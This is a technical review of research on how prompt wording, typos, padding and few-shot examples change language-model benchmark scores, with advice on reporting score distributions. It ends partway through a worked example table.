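*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) links sensitivity to minimal prompts, which neither describe the task nor list the allowed labels. With these prompts, which many sensitivity studies use, all the labels may have tiny probabilities, so ranking them gives a nearly arbitrary answer. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B averaged 51.2% on MMLU with ten minimal prompts, with a standard deviation of 20.7 points. With ten prompts that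 stated the task and the options, it averaged 68.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. On AG News, however, base models often did worse with clear instructions.

When a program scores the full text of each option, the wording of the options matters too. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), the correct option scored highest with a 3-billion-parameter model only after the researchers reworded it from "charge of -3" to "negative three charge".

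Ranking answer options by probability can be more stable than checking generated text. In *When Punctuation Matters* (2025), Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues varied capital letters, separators and option labels on 52 tasks. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy had an average standard deviation of about 16 points when the generated text had to match the answer exactly, but only 1.5 when the options were ranked by probability. Hua and colleagues had found ranking to be the unstable method for the same model. Seleznyov's prompts included two examples in the same layout as the question, which may have made the labels probable enough to rank reliably. Exact matching, meanwhile, rejects correct answers that are not in the expected form.

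The results on MATH support this explanation. The conventional program for that benchmark simplified expressions and recognized equivalent ones, and its scores showed about as little sensitivity to wording as the judge's. Scoring can therefore be stable without a language model, provided the program can recognize correct answers in the forms the models use.

### Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues found losses that rigid scoring cannot fully explain. They altered benchmark questions in 15 ways, in four groups:

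- **Word-level changes:** typos, missing common words, extra spaces, and merged or split words.
- **Padding:** spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at the beginning and end of the prompt.
- **Added text:** a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory restatement.
- **Paraphrases:** three kinds of rewording by GPT-4o.

GPT-5 checked whether 2,400 questions with the riskiest word-level changes were still answerable. It found only five that had lost crucial information, and its judgments mostly agreed with those of human experts on a smaller sample.

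This table gives the loss, in percentage points, from the most harmful change in each group. The scores are averages over the six benchmarks, with no examples in the prompt.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase | Average of the four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
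| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

These are worst cases, so they overstate the typical loss. Taking the worst score would show a loss even if the changes were harmless, because scores vary by chance. If each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the worst of three harmless variants will be about 0.8 points below average, and the worst of six about 1.3. Claude's 0.4-point loss from paraphrases could easily be chance. Its 6.5-point loss from word-level changes is too large for that, but it came from extra spaces between words, and spaces around punctuation lowered its score by only 0.2 points.

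The typos were also severe. The default setting gave each word a 50% chance of being misspelled, far more than in most real messages.

GPT-5's results are harder to interpret. Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning, so the results may not apply to GPT-5 at its normal settings. Each of the three paraphrases and three kinds of added text lowered its score by 4.0 to 5.7 points, and even spaces around punctuation lowered it by 3.7. Padding lowered it by less than a point. Losses this uniform might have a cause unrelated to wording, such as a difference in settings between runs or missing answers on one benchmark. The 95% interval for the paraphrase loss runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points, depending on which benchmarks the average includes, so a few benchmarks may account for most of the loss. The comparison with Claude is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5 is much more sensitive to paraphrases.

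### Dividing the variance

Brittlebench also measures how often the same question changes between right and wrong. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For one model on one benchmark, the variance of Y over all questions and wordings splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var_questions(average of Y over wordings) + Average_questions(variance of Y over wordings)

The first term is large when some questions are consistently easy for the model and others consistently hard, and the second is large when whether it gets a question right depends on the wording. Romanou and colleagues call the second term's share of the total the brittleness score.

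Here is an invented model's record on four questions in four wordings:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Average | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Question 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Question 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Half of all the answers are correct, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The variance of the four averages is 0.125, and the average of the four variances is also 0.125, so the brittleness score is 50%.

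If a model scores exactly 50% with every wording, the standard deviation that Hua and colleagues use to measure stability would be zero, but the model can still be very unstable by Brittlebench's measure.

The brittleness score was about 50% for most of the open models and more than 25% for the commercial ones. But it is a proportion, so it doesn't measure how many answers are unstable. Suppose a model always gets 98 of 100 questions right and gets the other two right with half of the wordings. Its brittleness score is also about 50%, although only 2% of the questions are unstable, compared with half of the questions in the table.

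Random variation also inflates the score. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so the second term includes changes that would have occurred even with the same wording. They describe this term as an upper limit. When a model can only guess the answers, the score can approach 100% because no question is consistently easier than another.

Small margins on questions the models can't answer may explain why GPQA was among the benchmarks with the highest brittleness scores. Romanou and colleagues instead suggest that models have become similarly good at GPQA and MMLU, which leaves sensitivity as the main difference between models. That is plausible for MMLU but not for GPQA, whose graduate-level questions are still hard for a model like Llama 3.1 8B.

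### Can both studies be right?

The two studies may disagree because they changed different things. Hua and colleagues reworded the instructions and changed the layout, while Brittlebench also corrupted words in the questions. If models handle paraphrases well and typos badly, both results could be correct.

The Brittlebench results mostly support this. Word-level changes lowered the scores of all eight models by 6.5 to 9.4 points, while paraphrases lowered the scores of every model except GPT-5 by at most 1.2 points. However, the paraphrases may have been unusually easy because GPT-4o wrote them and may have replaced awkward phrases with more standard ones. All three kinds of paraphrase raised the zero-shot scores of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B.

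Padding a prompt with quotation marks leaves its words intact, but it greatly lowered several open models' scores. The scoring method is a likely reason, because Brittlebench's program accepted only answers inside a particular pair of tags. With examples and quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%, well below the 20–25% expected from guessing among four or five options, so the model probably left out the tags in many of its replies.

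Brittlebench's tests with written answers show signs of the same problem. Qwen3-32B scored only 65.1% on the original GSM8K questions, although the older Qwen2.5-72B reached 95.8% after Cheng and colleagues repaired their script. The low score suggests that the program missed many correct answers. Padding lowered the score to 20.5% and may have caused the program to miss even more.

Word-level changes do seem to affect accuracy, though. In a separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5, Romanou and colleagues excluded questions for which they could not extract an answer. Typos, missing words and extra spaces still lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2%.

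The remaining disagreement is partly about whether to compare average scores or individual answers. Hua and colleagues had people check one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions were either right under every template or wrong under every template, compared with 52% on GPQA. The template therefore changed whether the model was right on almost half of the GPQA questions, although Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have little effect on correctness.

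A question counts as unstable if even one of its 12 answers differs from the rest, so each new template need not have changed half of the answers. The agreement statistic that Hua and colleagues give for GPQA implies that two templates led to different answers on at most about one question in six. This is a modest effect on a single score, but a user who depends on one particular answer could easily notice it.

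Researchers could test the reconciliation by having a judge re-score Brittlebench's saved replies. If scoring caused the losses from padding, re-scoring should remove most of them but leave the losses from typos.

### Why typos do more harm than paraphrases

A typo can break a familiar word into several rare tokens. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing one letter or swapping two neighbouring letters in 10% of the words, which is milder damage than Brittlebench's. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with changed letters and to 56.9% with swapped ones. Adding filler such as "um" or "you know" only lowered it to 84.0%, so the length of the prompt did not cause the larger drops.

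How unfamiliar the word fragments are seems to matter more than how many there are. The researchers tested Llama 3.3 70B with imitated text-scanning errors, which split words into more pieces than swapping letters did. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95% to 91% with scanning errors, while swapped letters lowered it to 79%. The researchers suggest that the pieces left by scanning errors followed patterns familiar to the model. However, each test had only 100 questions, so the four-point drop could be due to chance.

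Some of the losses on GSM8K may come from changes to the problem itself rather than from sensitivity to wording. When the swapped characters involved a number, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 33% otherwise. Swapping the digits of 48, for example, gives 84, and the model may have solved the new problem correctly.

Damaged words in a prompt can also cause errors in a model's output even when the model interprets the task correctly. In Brittlebench, word-level changes cut Qwen3-32B's score on a programming test from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models had copied the damaged words into their code, as in "return numbe r", so the code no longer ran.

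Reasoning at length does not reliably make models less sensitive to wording. In small samples, wrong letters lowered GPT-5.4's score by 9.3 points with reasoning off and by 14.7 with reasoning set to high. In Brittlebench, written reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's loss from 2.8 points to 2.4. But it also reduced errors on the original questions, so the altered questions raised the error rate by about a third with or without reasoning.

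Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, examined how prompts with the same meaning differ inside a model. They treat the model as a function of its internal state h, a long list of numbers. If two prompts produce states that differ by Δh, the change in the log-probability of an answer is, approximately, at most

‖gradient‖ × ‖Δh‖

The gradient describes how strongly the answer's log-probability responds to small changes in the state, and the bars denote length. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the states of equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. In Qwen1.5-4B, typos moved the state most, followed by changes in spacing and capitals, then paraphrases. These changes rank in the same order by how much they harmed performance in Brittlebench.

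Liu and Chu conclude that models are sensitive to wording because they push the internal states of equivalent prompts apart instead of grouping them together. Their evidence for this is weak. The distance between the states may grow partly because the state vectors get longer in later layers. A high upper limit on how much the answer can change allows a large change but doesn't show that one occurs. Forcing the two states to be equal at one layer reduced sensitivity, but this is almost inevitable, since everything after that layer depends on the state. They tested no model above 4 billion parameters.

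### Do examples make a model steadier?

Examples can reduce sensitivity by making the task and the form of the answer clear whatever the wording. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, studied 50 open models, mainly with five templates that differed in details such as capital letters and separators. They looked at how combinations of words in a question affect the log-odds of the correct answer, v. For two words, such as "green" and "hand" in the idiom "green hand" (a beginner), the effect of the combination is

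I = v(both words) − v(only "green") − v(only "hand") + v(neither)

One study measured sensitivity to wording by masking words and running the model again. Its sensitivity score is the average relative change in the important effects between two templates, on a scale from 0 to 2. Scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3.

Few-shot examples lowered the score in every model tested, and for most models the largest drop came with the first example. Instruction-tuned models had lower scores than base models, as did larger models compared with smaller ones. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, had higher scores than models that use all of it.

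These scores describe the model's internals, not its answers. Even when the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the important effects reversed or changed by more than a factor of two. The margin argument can explain this, because large internal changes don't alter the answer as long as no other answer becomes more likely. Still, models with lower scores tended to give more consistent answers.

Pecher and colleagues found that examples can also make a model more sensitive to wording. They added two examples per label to ten minimal prompts for SST-2, a film review dataset, and compared label probabilities. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy rose from 84.8% to 95.1%, and the standard deviation between prompts fell from 4.0 points to 0.4. For the base version, average accuracy rose from 69.2% to 75.1%, but the standard deviation grew from 7.3 points to 20.0.

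Brittlebench's results are also mixed. Its rankings of six open models were more stable with examples: the average correlation between rankings with and without typos was 0.82 in zero-shot tests and 0.95 in few-shot tests. But the stability of rankings also depends on how far apart the models' scores are, and examples widened the gap between the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models from 1.7 points to 4.3.

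Scores were often less stable with examples. The worst kind of padding lowered scores more in few-shot prompts for four of the six models, and Qwen3-8B's loss grew from 16.5 points to 27.3. Typos lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 7.5 points without examples and by 18.3 with them. Unreadable answers may explain part of this, as with Llama 3.1 8B.

### Size and training

Larger models' scores usually, but not always, vary less with prompt layout. In Seleznyov's tests on ten tasks, the gap between the best and worst layouts averaged 16.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 4.5 for DeepSeek V3 and 3.2 for GPT-4.1. The gap for the two large models still reached 8 to 10 points on single tasks. DeepSeek V3 varied more than GPT-4.1 even though its accuracy was 12 points higher.

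*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that larger size and instruction tuning do not reliably make models less sensitive to wording. In one study it cites, the standard deviation between prompts rose slightly from the 7-billion- to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-chat, from 0.133 to 0.156, even though the larger model scored higher on average. The larger model's best and worst prompts were 45 points apart. Those models date from 2023, and the finding may not hold for newer ones. In a more recent example from Brittlebench, however, padding lowered Qwen3-8B's score by more than twice as much as it lowered the smaller Qwen3-4B's.

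Size and training could reduce a model's sensitivity by widening its margins, the gaps in probability between its top two answers, or by reducing how far a new wording shifts them. Researchers could separate these two effects in models that supply token probabilities by recording the margin for each question under several wordings. If two models' margins shift by similar amounts but one model has many more near-ties, the difference in sensitivity comes from their confidence. If their margins are similar but one model's shift further, the wording itself affects that model more.

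## How to report prompt sensitivity in a capability evaluation

A score from one prompt does not show how much it would change with different examples or wording. An evaluator who tests many prompts still has to summarize the results in a few numbers, and which numbers to report depends on the claim they are meant to support.

### Matching the summary to the claim

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested 20 models on 39 tasks, mostly with instructions that GPT-3.5-Turbo had paraphrased. They argue that the purpose of an evaluation should determine how its results are combined. If a model scores s₁, …, sₘ with m prompts on the same questions, the basic summaries are

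- mean: s̄ = (s₁ + … + sₘ) / m
- standard deviation: √( Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)² / m )
- minimum: the lowest sᵢ
- maximum: the highest sᵢ

Two invented models show how much the choice matters:

| | Model E | Model F |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy with five prompts | 78, 79, 80, 81, 82 | 55, 80, 84, 88, 93 |
| Mean | 80 | 80 |
| Standard deviation | 1.4 | 13.2 |
| Minimum | 78 | 55 |
| Maximum | 82 | 93 |

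The models are equally good on average. Model E is the safer choice if users write their own prompts, and Model F is better for a company that can find one good prompt and keep using it.

Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a combined score, the maximum multiplied by 1 − (maximum − mean), with scores between 0 and 1. Reporting the separate numbers is better, because the combined score is 0.804 for Model E and 0.809 for Model F, which hides the difference a buyer would want to know about.

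A claim about typical use needs the mean over plausible prompts, because the prompt that comes with a benchmark may not be typical. In a small test of four OpenAI models, Mizrahi and colleagues found that the original instructions beat the estimated average over paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. The mean depends on which prompts the evaluator considers plausible. Including Brittlebench's heavy typos, for example, would lower the mean a lot.

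A claim about reliability should include the model's scores on the prompts where it does worst. In the same test, GPT-3.5-Turbo had to compare the lengths of two words. With one wording, its accuracy was 4% when the words had no quotation marks around them and 70% when they did. A mean over many prompts would hide a failure like that. The minimum would show it, but the minimum can fall and not rise as the evaluator adds prompts, so minimums from 10 prompts and from 100 are not comparable. A low percentile is more stable. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) suggests the 5th percentile for users who know nothing about prompt writing, the median for typical use and the 95th percentile for experts.

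A claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems, needs the best score found after a serious effort to elicit that ability. The mean is misleading because someone trying to misuse the model needs only one prompt that works. If 2% of prompts elicit the ability, a test of ten random prompts has an 82% chance of missing it, and it takes about 150 prompts to cut that chance to 5%.

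Trying random wordings is also a weak search. A serious search would include solved examples, more time to reason, suitable tools, repeated attempts and a check for correct answers that the scoring program rejected. An evaluator who had tested GPT-5.4 on BFCL with only the zero-shot prompt would have concluded that it could barely make the tool calls, which it mostly got right when given three examples. Even a thorough search only establishes that the model can do at least this well, so the evaluator should state what the search covered.

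### Why the best prompt's score is too high

The highest score among many prompts usually overstates that prompt's true accuracy, because it is partly due to luck. If 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 70%, and chance moves each measured score independently with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the 20 will score about 73.7% on average. The best of 5 would average about 72.3% and the best of 100 about 75.0%, so trying more prompts raises the expected top score even when no prompt is better than the others.

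The solution is to choose the prompt using one set of questions and measure its score on another, as Mizrahi and colleagues advise. The new score will reflect any real advantage the prompt has, but not the luck that helped it score highest on the first set. In this example, the chosen prompt would average 70% on the new questions. The same applies to choosing the number of few-shot examples.

The best prompt can change from one sample of questions to another. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 20 prompts for each of two benchmarks on three small models, using five random samples of questions. With 200 MMLU questions per sample, Mistral-7B had a different best prompt in each of the five samples. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rankings of all 20 prompts agreed well between samples, with an average correlation of 0.86, but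 four different prompts still ranked first across the five samples. The good prompts' scores were too close to separate, although the bad prompts were easy to identify.

Du and colleagues suggest penalizing prompts whose scores vary. Instead of the highest mean, they choose the highest value of

s̄ − z × σ / √K

where σ is the standard deviation of a prompt's scores over K samples and z sets the size of the penalty. They then measured the chosen prompt on a sample that had played no part in the choice. They conclude that the penalty makes selection more robust, but the evidence is thin. In 18 comparisons, it led to higher accuracy in six, lower accuracy in four and no change in eight.

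This bias makes the model look more capable than it is, so it is less of a problem for a claim that the model lacks an ability. Testing the model on new questions is still useful for checking whether a surprisingly high score was real.

### Estimating the distribution cheaply

Running 100 prompts on all of MMLU takes about 1.4 million answers. Estimating only the mean takes far fewer. Mizrahi and colleagues did this for the OpenAI models by picking a random paraphrase for each question, so that one pass through the questions gave an estimate of the average over all paraphrases. They repeated this 20 times to make the estimate more precise. However, one pass can't show how well the best and worst prompts perform.

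Maia Polo and colleagues developed PromptEval to estimate the whole distribution. It tests each prompt on only a few questions and fills in the rest with a statistical model similar to the one that Land and Bikel used to find faulty questions. In the simplest version, the probability that prompt i leads to a correct answer on question j is

P = σ(θᵢ − βⱼ)

where θᵢ is the quality of the prompt, βⱼ is the difficulty of the question and σ is the S-shaped curve from Land and Bikel's formula. This is how the method shares information. A question's results under other prompts show how hard it is, so a prompt that happened to get hard questions doesn't look worse than it is. The procedure is to

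1. spread the available tests evenly, so that every prompt gets about the same number of questions and every question about the same number of prompts;
2. fit θ and β to the results, which takes a few seconds on a laptop;
3. estimate each prompt's score from its actual results and the predictions for the questions it was not tested on;
4. sort the estimated scores and read off the percentiles.

Step 3 is a weighted average. If 7 of 10 questions were answered correctly with a prompt and the model predicts 62% accuracy on the other 90, the prompt's estimated score is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 62% = 62.8%. More advanced versions also use features of the prompts, such as punctuation or a numerical summary of meaning, so that results from one prompt help estimate the scores of similar prompts.

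On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated score percentiles across 100 prompts using about as many evaluations as running two prompts in full. The median was the easiest to estimate. The extremes needed more evaluations, and claims about reliability and dangerous abilities depend on them.

The formula also assumes that a better prompt helps on every question, so it can't represent a change that fixes some answers and breaks others, as few-shot examples did for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K. It could still estimate the overall scores correctly, so PromptEval is suitable for showing how scores vary but not for finding unstable answers.

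Maia Polo and colleagues also ran 15 open models on MMLU with all 100 prompts. Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every prompt, and averages over all 57 subjects varied relatively little between prompts. Within a single subject, the gap between the best and worst prompts was typically about 10 points. Among 100 normally distributed scores, a gap of that size corresponds to a standard deviation of only about 2 points, and part of that variation will be chance because each subject has only a few hundred questions.

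PromptEval requires a list of prompts and doesn't determine how long the list should be. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *RELIABLEEVAL*, address that question. They call an evaluation with n random prompts reliable if the mean and the variance (the squared standard deviation) are both unlikely to miss their true values by more than a chosen margin. Their recipe is to

1. choose the margin and the acceptable risk of missing it, for which they suggest 0.01 (one percentage point, for the mean) and 10%;
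2. define the possible prompts, for instance by varying the instruction, the order of the options and the choice of examples;
3. run one reference model with many prompts, take repeated subsets of the results, and find the smallest subset size that nearly always stays within the margin;
4. test every model with that number of random prompts and report the distribution of its scores.

For the mean, a standard formula gives roughly the same answer as step 3. If s is the standard deviation between prompts and ε the margin, the required number is

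n ≈ (1.96 × s / ε)²

The factor 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk. Lior and colleagues aim for 10%, but their method takes the 95th percentile of the size of the error, so it is stricter than they intended.

Five models were tested with five-shot prompts. On MMLU, the standard deviation between prompts was 5.6 points for DeepSeek-V3 and at most about 1.5 for the other four. On GPQA-Diamond, it was 7.1 points for DeepSeek-V3. By the formula, a standard deviation of 1.4 points requires about 8 prompts, and one of 7.1 points requires about 195. An evaluator who chooses the number of prompts based on a model whose scores vary little will therefore test too few prompts for a model whose scores vary more.

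The recipe can also underestimate how many prompts are needed. Lior and colleagues treat the results from 100 prompts as the truth. If they draw the subsets from those same 100 results, the error shrinks to zero as the subset size approaches 100, whatever the model. For DeepSeek-V3 on GPQA, the recipe would then give about 67 prompts instead of 195.

DeepSeek-V3's average on GPQA was 0.29, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing. The scoring program may often have failed to read the model's answers, which would explain much of the variation. Running more prompts can't correct for that, so evaluators should check for parse failures before calculating how many prompts to run.

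### Rerunning HELM with better prompts

HELM, Stanford's collection of benchmarks, normally gives every model the same prompt. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, reran seven of its benchmarks with six models and five kinds of prompt. Three of the benchmarks were general and four medical. The baseline was HELM's zero-shot prompt without chain of thought. The other prompts came from DSPy, a program that puts prompts into a fixed structure and can search for better ones:

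- **New layout:** HELM's instruction in DSPy's structure, with no examples.
- **Chain of thought:** the same, with a request to reason step by step.
- **Examples:** the same again, plus up to three solved examples. DSPy collected cases that the model had answered correctly, tried 16 random combinations and kept the best.
- **Examples and instructions:** a search over both examples and rewritten instructions.

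DSPy chose the examples and instructions on questions outside the test. These are the average accuracies in percent over the seven benchmarks:

| Model | HELM prompt | New layout | Chain of thought | Examples | Examples and instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 59.7 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
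| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 59.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 49.3 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 60.4 |
| Average | 60.5 | 61.4 | 66.2 | 66.5 | 66.2 |

Chain-of-thought prompting added 4.8 points on average, and the examples added only 0.3 more. Comparing HELM's prompt directly with the example prompt would have made the examples appear to add 6 points. Asking for reasoning had no effect on o3 Mini, a reasoning model that does this by default.

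Examples had a small effect on average but larger effects on single benchmarks. Compared with chain of thought alone, they raised GPT-4o's score on MMLU-Pro by 3.5 points and lowered its score on GPQA by 3.2, though the GPQA change could easily be due to chance with 446 questions. In one case, the search over instructions lowered a score substantially, taking Llama 3.3 70B from 68.5% to 56.5% on MMLU-Pro. DSPy compared prompts for that benchmark on only 35 questions, so each candidate's score had a standard error of about 8 points.

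Chain of thought also made scores vary less between prompts in the one comparison that measured this. On MedCalc-Bench, which asks for medical calculations from patient notes, Qwen3 4B averaged 8.7% over three prompts without chain of thought, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. With chain of thought, it averaged 21.7% over three prompts, with a standard deviation of 1.0 points. For GPT-4o, the standard deviation fell from 1.0 to 0.2 points. Three prompts are too few to estimate the spread precisely, but it fell for both models.

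Aali and colleagues report that rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks when each model had its best prompt. Some of these changes are convincing. On GSM8K, GPT-4o was 2.9 points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash with HELM's prompt but six to eight points ahead with each of the three chain-of-thought prompts. Other changes are too close to call. On MedCalc-Bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet overtook o3 Mini by 35.3% to 34.7%, but those scores come from different kinds of prompt. When both models had the same chain-of-thought prompt, Claude led by about a point or less with two of the three prompts, and o3 Mini led slightly with the third.

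The limit on reply length may also have affected the results. Aali and colleagues capped replies at under 200 tokens, which is short for step-by-step reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never scored above 84.0% on GSM8K, far below the older Qwen2.5-72B's score in Cheng's experiment. Truncated replies could explain this gap, but Aali and colleagues don't report parse failures.

### What evaluators and developers disclose

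The four public libraries whose GPQA-Diamond templates Epoch AI compared also differ in their default settings:

| Library | Asks for step-by-step reasoning | Prescribes the form of the last line | Default temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | Yes | No | 0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Yes | Yes | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | No | No | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | No | Yes | 0.5 |

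Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each word. At 0 it always picks the most probable one. None of the four templates contains examples. Two of the libraries also add a general instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant", though one of them does so only for certain models.

In its own tests, Epoch AI asks for step-by-step reasoning without examples, gives no general instruction and uses each developer's default temperature. According to the notes to its benchmarking hub, it publishes the code for its tasks and, for most benchmarks, every reply and how it was scored. This makes it easy to investigate surprising scores. For example, Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA-Diamond, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because its answers were often not in the required format.

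Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA-Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI suspects that different settings caused the gap, but notes that evaluators often don't publish their prompts or temperature, which makes such disagreements hard to resolve.

Published and independent scores agree more closely for newer models. When Epoch AI compared published GPQA scores with its own for one leading model from each of eight developers, none differed significantly. GPT-5, for instance, had a published score of 85.7% and scored 84.5% in Epoch AI's test. The standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so the comparison could have missed a 4-point discrepancy in any one model. It also covers only one benchmark, on which prompts now make little difference for most reasoning models.

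Developers' notes on their evaluations include more about attempts and reasoning settings than about prompts. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3.5 Flash specifies single attempts and default sampling settings, and names the source of many scores, but it doesn't give the wording of the prompts or the number of examples. For GPT-5.5 and Claude models, Google by default uses the scores that OpenAI and Anthropic published, at the highest reasoning setting available, but it takes many others from public leaderboards or its own runs. The models in the table may therefore have been tested with different prompts, and readers can't tell from the note whether they were.

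Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* is more detailed. It describes the answer format for some benchmarks, such as a boxed letter, and names the models that graded open answers, but it doesn't give the number of examples either. For rival models, Meta usually reports the higher of the developer's score and its own. This favors rivals and, on average, slightly overstates their scores, because the higher of two noisy scores is biased upward, as is the best score from several prompts. If each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the bias is about 1.1 points.

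The number of attempts per problem matters as much as the prompt. Google's *Model Evaluation* for Gemini 3 Deep Think (February 2026) gave every model eight attempts per problem on a physics benchmark and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. These scores therefore aren't comparable with single-attempt scores elsewhere.

Unequal prompting can decide a comparison between models, as in Google's 2023 announcement that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU, compared with 86.4% for GPT-4. Gemini Ultra's score came from chain of thought with 32 sampled answers per question, and GPT-4's from an ordinary five-shot prompt. Google's technical report also compared the models using the same method for both, and the ranking depended on the method. Gemini Ultra led by 90.0% to 87.3% with chain of thought and 32 samples, but GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7% with five examples and direct answers.

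### The same prompt for every model, or each model's best?

Giving every model the same prompt is simple, cheap and easy to repeat. It also prevents an evaluator from working harder on one model than on another. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* uses identical conditions for all models and flexible answer extraction, so that a model doesn't lose points for a valid answer in an unexpected form. Epoch AI warns that tailoring the set-up to each model risks optimizing for the benchmark itself.

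Giving every model the same prompt isn't necessarily fair. Lu and colleagues found that a good order of examples for one model was often a bad one for another, and several models keep to the answer format they learned in training whatever the prompt asks for. Meta encountered an extreme case on a benchmark where models have to locate a button or menu on a screen. Gemini's documentation puts the vertical coordinate first, so Meta used that order for Gemini. Meta suspected that Grok 4.2 used a different coordinate system from the one requested, and left out its score because it might not reflect the model's ability.

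Giving each model its best prompt avoids such problems and comes closer to the performance a company gets if it adapts its prompts to the model it buys. The set-up can greatly affect the scores of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, Epoch AI reports that changing the software that runs the agent makes a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

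A model's best score depends on how much effort went into its prompts. A developer knows its own model well and may have spent months on its prompts, but only an afternoon on a rival's. Even with equal effort, taking the maximum favours models whose scores vary more across prompts. In the invented example at the start of this section, Model F would beat Model E by 11 points, although their average scores are equal.

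For general comparisons between models, it is better to give every model the same varied set of prompts and compare the average scores. This prevents any single wording from determining the ranking and requires no prompt tuning. To measure what each model can do at its best, the evaluator should search for prompts separately for each model, with the same number of candidates and the same budget, and then test the selected prompts on new questions. The two methods measure different things, so an evaluator with the resources for both should publish both results.

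### A worked example of a report

Here is what a full report could look like for two invented models, P and Q, on 1,000 science questions with four options each. Both models received this zero-shot prompt:

```
Answer the multiple-choice question. End with a line of the form
"Answer: X", where X is A, B, C or D.

{question}
A. {option 1}
B. {option 2}
C. {option 3}
D. {option 4}
```

The evaluator also records everything else that another person would need to repeat the test:

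- **Few-shot prompt:** the same instruction, then five examples in the same layout, each ending with "Answer:" and the correct letter, then the test question. The examples show no reasoning.
- **Source of the examples:** ten random sets of five, in random order, from 400 questions outside the test. Both models received the same ten sets.
- **Other wordings:** 20 zero-shot templates with different instructions and layouts, all included in full in an appendix.
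- **Reasoning and sampling:** medium reasoning for both models, temperature 1.0, and at most 8,000 tokens per reply. No reply reached the limit.
- **Access:** the exact version of each model, through its developer's own interface, with the dates of the runs and no general instruction.
- **Scoring:** a program reads the letter on the last line that starts with "Answer:". Unreadable replies count as wrong. The code and all replies are public.

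The first table shows how the few-shot examples affect scores. Its intervals come from paired comparisons on the same questions and include the variation from the choice of examples.

| | Model P | Model Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot error rate | 8.0% | 16.0% |
| Few-shot error rate, average of ten sets | 7.6% | 9.0% |
| Few-shot error rate, best and worst set | 6.7% and 8.5% | 6.9% and 11.6% |
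| Errors fixed per set, on average | 24 | 95 |
| New errors per set, on average | 20 | 25 |
| Gain in points (95% interval) | 0.4 (−1.0 to 1.8) | 7.0 (4.7 to 9.3) |
| Relative error reduction | 5% | 44% |
| Parse failure rate, zero-shot | 0.2% | 5.0% |
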